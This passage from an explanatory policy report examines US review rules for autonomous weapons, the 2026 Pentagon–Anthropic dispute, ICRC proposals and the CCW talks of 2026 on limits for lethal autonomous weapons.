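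| A burnt-out launcher with children playing on it | The same question about non-targets | The drone looks for launchers and does not look for people |
| A launcher outside the rectangle | Will the drone keep to its area, or stop if it cannot? | Its estimate of its own position is wrong |
| A launcher whose crew is driving it over to surrender | None directly | The drone has found the right object in the right place |

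The question about risks to non-targets is the most useful one here, because it covers the plan for using the weapon as well as the software. The reviewers could ask which other vehicles in farming country have six wheels and a long load, though they can only ask about risks that somebody has thought of. They could also require tests with drilling rigs and cranes, or a rule that the drone turns away if it detects people.

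They must also check that the service will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. If the drone destroys a drilling rig, these measures might prevent the same mistake from happening again. But a drone without a link can't send back any data, so the service would learn of the strike only if somebody found the wreckage or the farmers reported it.

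Where the army uses the drone matters as much. Software that reviewers approved for a desert with almost no civilian traffic could do far more harm among farms, where a much larger share of the vehicles would be civilian. Commanders have to respect the terms of the approval, and a version intended for a substantially different environment needs a new review. This could prevent the worst misreadings of an area, but it depends on somebody deciding that farmland in harvest season is "substantially" different from farmland in winter.

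Reviewers approve a type of weapon for a type of mission, but restraint usually depends on the facts of a particular attack. A review held years earlier cannot establish whether a crew is surrendering when the drone attacks. The reviewers could still reduce the danger by requiring a receiver for an abort order or a search shorter than 45 minutes. The directive's rule on human judgment would entitle them to refuse approval otherwise, but the directive does not oblige them to do so.

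### Arguments over the definitions and the secrecy

Officials presented the 2023 revision as a clarification. Garamone (2023) wrote in the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the directive was unchanged. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy and a co-author of the nine-country experiment on automation bias, told Breaking Defense that the approval requirements had not changed. He called the new working group "good governance" because it would assemble the information that senior leaders needed. Advocates and experts who spoke to the same outlet found the new text, which had grown from 15 pages to 24, more helpful than restrictive. It added no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

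That is a fair defence of the directive as a procedure, since engineers who know what three senior officials will ask can design for those questions, and a weapon that fails early costs less than one that fails in the field. It is harder to tell whether the procedure has ever stopped a bad weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Either nobody had proposed a weapon that required the review in seven years, or the services had designed or classified their weapons to be exempt. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons. In 2026 DefenseScoop still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

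Human Rights Watch also criticises the waiver and asks for more transparency. The department has good reasons to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but publishing how many weapons it had reviewed, rejected and exempted would not help an enemy much. Without those numbers, Congress and the public have to take the quality of the reviews on trust.

Other critics think the definitions are out of date. Tan (2026) argues for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, citing the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people apply the term to the drone or missile and overlook the software that commands it. Such software may soon combine sensor data, choose targets and assign weapons to them without an operator, while each weapon only goes where it is sent.

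Software that prioritises targets for an operator does not make a weapon autonomous under the directive, however quickly the operator agrees. Maven reportedly prioritised targets in the campaign that included the attack on the school at Minab. The senior review would therefore not have applied to that attack, although the speed of targeting may have contributed to the error.

Bondar and Mande explain the problem more clearly than their remedy. They first define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would still exclude Maven as used in Iran. They then say the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include software that schedules fuel deliveries. Three officials could not carefully review so many systems. A narrower rule could cover software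 that nominates targets and require tests of how often its users catch its mistakes.

### The push for speed in 2026

In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered the armed forces to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and accused earlier administrations of imposing undue bureaucracy. The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable. The updated directive must be consistent with the memorandum, and the department must review the directive every year.

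The memorandum's definition of "controllability" could turn out to be stricter than the 2023 directive. It requires the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Read literally, this would rule out a drone that nobody can contact after launch. But "as needed" could be read to allow such drones, and an administration that wants faster deployment may well read it that way. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The range might provide the physical testing Cummings calls for, though it appears in a passage about computing facilities and may mean something else.

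In a letter to the Pentagon that month about the risks of a hurried revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets, from attacking American troops. He also warned that an incident could lead other countries to withdraw basing or overflight rights, and that an enemy might deliberately provoke one by manipulating a weapon fielded in haste. Restraint in joint doctrine rests on the same reasoning. Bondar and Mande reply to the general case for caution that delay has risks too, because Russia learns from every autonomous weapon it uses. Their proposal to experiment in exercises first would address part of Gallego's concern.

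The number of weapons to review may soon rise steeply. The Pentagon set up a group for autonomous warfare in late 2025 with $225 million, and its 2027 budget request was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command at the end of September that would buy and operate drones for all the services. The command is due to begin work on 1 October 2027, according to a memo Vincent described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

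The command is to have "service-like authorities", which include buying equipment. The 2023 directive applies to every command, so the new command's weapons would need approval. But the directive requires only the heads of the services, the special operations command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review. An updated text should add the new commander to that list.

Some senators want limits set in law, which a defense secretary could not rewrite. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) recorded a Senate committee's approval. The full Senate and the House would still have to agree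 on a text and the president would have to sign it, and it is unclear whether the provision survived. If it required only human authority over an attack and responsibility for it, it would not put a human in the loop, because a commander who launches a drone to search for lorries already has both.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, whose model Claude runs inside the American version of Maven, had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company considered current models too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Trump responded on 27 February, the day before the Iran campaign began, by telling federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of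 Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar Pentagon contractors and suppliers from working with the company.

Directive 3000.09 could not settle the dispute, because it allows autonomous weapons that pass review and Anthropic's condition was stricter. The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that troops could die if a supplier withdrew software during a war. Bondar and Mande similarly argue that the government should own the software that coordinates drones, which they compare with the nuclear arsenal.

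Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. The department's own reliability principle limits AI to well-defined, tested uses, and general-purpose models are not made to tell a rocket launcher from a drilling rig. Refusing a use before signing a contract also endangers nobody in the field, unlike switching off a system that soldiers already depend on.

The June memorandum blurs this difference. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces rely on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The ban on disabling a system is easy to justify, but it is less clear whether a company that refuses from the start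 to supply models for autonomous weapons would break the policy. If it would, companies would have a strong financial reason not to impose such limits, and restraint would depend more on a review whose results the Pentagon does not publish.

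## The UN talks on limits for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only the American armed forces, and the president can order it rewritten. A treaty could bind several armies at once. That would matter most where neither side wants to give up an advantage alone. In Ukraine, for example, jamming gives both armies a reason to remove the human operator.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Its five protocols contain the limits and cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. The 1995 laser protocol is the most encouraging precedent, because states banned blinding lasers before armies had put them into general use.

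The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to SIPRI, this is among the most prominent criticisms of the talks. But the rule has a purpose, since limits that the main military powers reject would not restrain the armies with the most advanced weapons.

Most of the work takes place in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the law of armed conflict applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. The principles are not binding and contain no bans. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an "instrument" by 2026, but they did not decide what kind, such as a treaty or a political declaration.

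### The ICRC's two bans and its limits

Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. States would restrict the remaining weapons by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale, according to the German parliament's research paper *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026). The ICRC also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene. Each measure would reduce some errors but rule out some military uses.

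| Measure | Error it would reduce | Military use it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Attacks on objects nobody expected the weapon to react to | Weapons that keep learning in the field, for example to recognise a new decoy |
| Ban on targeting people | Attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers | Drones that hunt infantry, and automatic guns that guard a trench |
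| Only military objectives by nature | Attacks on a bus or house that troops have left | Attacks on civilian lorries and buildings while the enemy is using them |
| Limited duration | Attacks based on old information | Munitions that wait for hours until a radar switches on |
| Limited area | Attacks in places nobody checked | Searches for launchers that have driven away |
| Limited number of attacks | One mistake repeated against many targets | Large swarms that overwhelm a defence |
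| Only where there are no civilians | Harm to bystanders | Most fighting in towns |
| Human supervision | Mistakes a person could notice in time | Attacks through heavy jamming, or too fast for people to follow |

The cost of an area limit is easy to estimate. Suppose a scout sees a rocket launcher that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction. After 20 minutes it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of

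π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres

A drone limited to 50 square kilometres could search only 16% of that area. To search everywhere the target could have gone, it would have to arrive within about eight minutes of the sighting. The limit would also protect everyone living in the other 264 square kilometres from the drone.

An enemy who learns that a munition searches for only one hour can get around this time limit by switching off the radar and waiting. But that hour without radar may give the attacker's aircraft all the time they need.

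Limiting the number of attacks works only if someone checks the results. Suppose fifty drones run the same software, which mistakes a local type of tractor for a launcher. If a person inspects the damage after every five attacks, before more drones take off, the mistake should destroy at most five tractors. Without that inspection, the limit only slows the damage.

The ban on targeting people is the most contested measure. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes text that covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase also used in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The text would also cover weapons with a target profile that represents people. A drone that looks for tanks would remain legal even though a tank has a crew.

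The ban would cover the drones at Bakhmut if their software recognised soldiers, but not if it recognised only the truck. It would not cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, which was searching for propane tanks. Limiting targets to military objectives by nature would have ruled out that attack, since a petrol station is not one. The two measures therefore work best together.

The ICRC bases its legal case for the ban on the difficulty of recognising people who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects that if armies developed such weapons, armed groups would acquire them and police would use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Where artillery is the only alternative, a supporter of the weapons could fairly answer that a commander without them may shell a trench instead, which would also kill a soldier who was about to surrender. But Ukraine and Russia both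 have large numbers of piloted drones.

### The expert group's report of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The elements set out in the report are not binding. They begin with a definition in paragraph 25, which covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator, "in a way that results in loss of life". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the definition phrase by phrase.

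According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said shortly before the definition was adopted that he understood it to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a Patriot battery would probably count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew kept the automatic mode off.

In den Bosch also distinguished between a group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. Only a weapon that chooses from a class clearly meets the definition. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction, and it leaves the same doubt about whether the Zaporizhzhia drone qualifies, because the drone had to pick a tank at one petrol station.

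Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! article, is more concerned about the words "operating together". An earlier draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts the weapon needed to work. The new words could describe a loose network in which one sensor detects a target, a program elsewhere confirms it and another machine attacks. The parts might change from one attack to the next, and a sensor might need a legal review as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts it.

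A broad reading would help because a review would then cover the target database, where the error at Minab reportedly began, as well as the missile. But people approved the attacks in Iran, and SIPRI concluded from an earlier draft that the group's definition would not cover software that only advises people.

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the following week, the chair summarizes the adopted text. The text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and states how people should exercise them. It also contains measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, which depend on people being able to understand the weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. The July draft, as the ICRC described it, was more specific about preparation, calling for tests in realistic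 and varied environments and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions.

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) shows what control during an attack could involve. Users would have had to limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. The weapon could not have changed its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during use. Türkiye recorded a narrower understanding of the final text, saying that a weapon may act by itself within limits a person approved beforehand and that control does not mean constant direct control in every phase. On that reading, nobody needs to be in or on the loop after launch.

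**Lost communications and self-deactivation.** The December draft required that people be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" meant that a drone could meet this requirement even if it lost its radio link or never had one. A drone like the Molniya, for example, could have met it without an antenna, as long as a timer shut the drone down at the end of its mission.

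In the final week, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement by the lawyer Bonnie Docherty, asked states to keep the ability to deactivate a weapon and to let only people change its targets. In den Bosch's summary of the adopted report mentioned neither deactivation nor lost links. The Bundestag paper lists lost links as a special case and names five criteria for effective control: understanding the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention and clear responsibility. A drone without a link can meet the criteria of understanding, predictability and responsibility, but nobody can monitor it or intervene.

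Delegates still disagreed over where to put the word "human". The ICRC described the July draft as requiring "human judgement and control", but by the last evening the phrase was "control and human judgment". In the later wording, "control" might include control by software. Docherty wanted "human" to apply to both words. Ireland proposed edits on the same point, which Singapore welcomed, according to another United Nations transcript.

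By July the draft also no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature, and it did not ban targeting people. The ICRC asked for both but still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes and the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the group's progress but was good enough to start negotiations from.

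Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text only restates duties each state already has, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Austria accepted the same report as the basis for a treaty, so the consensus did not settle whether the group's work should lead to one.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference ran from Monday 16 November to early Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. According to Jurist, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The coalition's own headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, presents all 98 as supporters. The figure may also include states outside the convention,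 as the coalition's August count did. That count found more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties to the convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how the proposal shrank.

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
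| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", and a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", partly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

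Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This account comes from Løvold, who favours a treaty. Much of it is based on closed meetings and corridor talk, but the final wording is consistent with it.

The expert group will develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. It will then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

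Russia argues that the law of armed conflict already applies in full to weapons with AI. It told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for extra precautionary restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its form. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. China did not take a side as plainly. It called for developing the rules further within the convention and for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

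States that want a treaty reply that existing law was not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria added that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way, which would weaken it. It also warned that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing, since the group had already discussed the subject for ten years.

Russia is right that existing law already forbids the worst uses of autonomous weapons, such as launching one without knowing what it might attack. But existing law does little to stop a force from buying only drones that cannot receive an abort order. Years before any attack, a treaty could require drones to have a receiver for such orders or limit how long they can search for a target. This is a better argument for new rules than the claim that autonomous weapons operate outside the law. Military powers resist such rules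 because a fixed limit would apply even where a longer search would endanger no civilians, such as over an empty stretch of sea.

The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result "an empty agreement".

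The Swiss view has some merit, because the group's previous task was to formulate elements and its new task is to write an instrument. But every state that blocked the word "negotiate" can also block a binding protocol in 2028, and two more years of talks give armies time to build the weapons into their plans. The new mandate also does not restore the ban on targeting people. Less than two weeks after the conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for states to return urgently to that ban.

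Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the CCW did this when they negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without giving anyone a veto. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind many armies quickly, but probably not those using the weapons in Ukraine.
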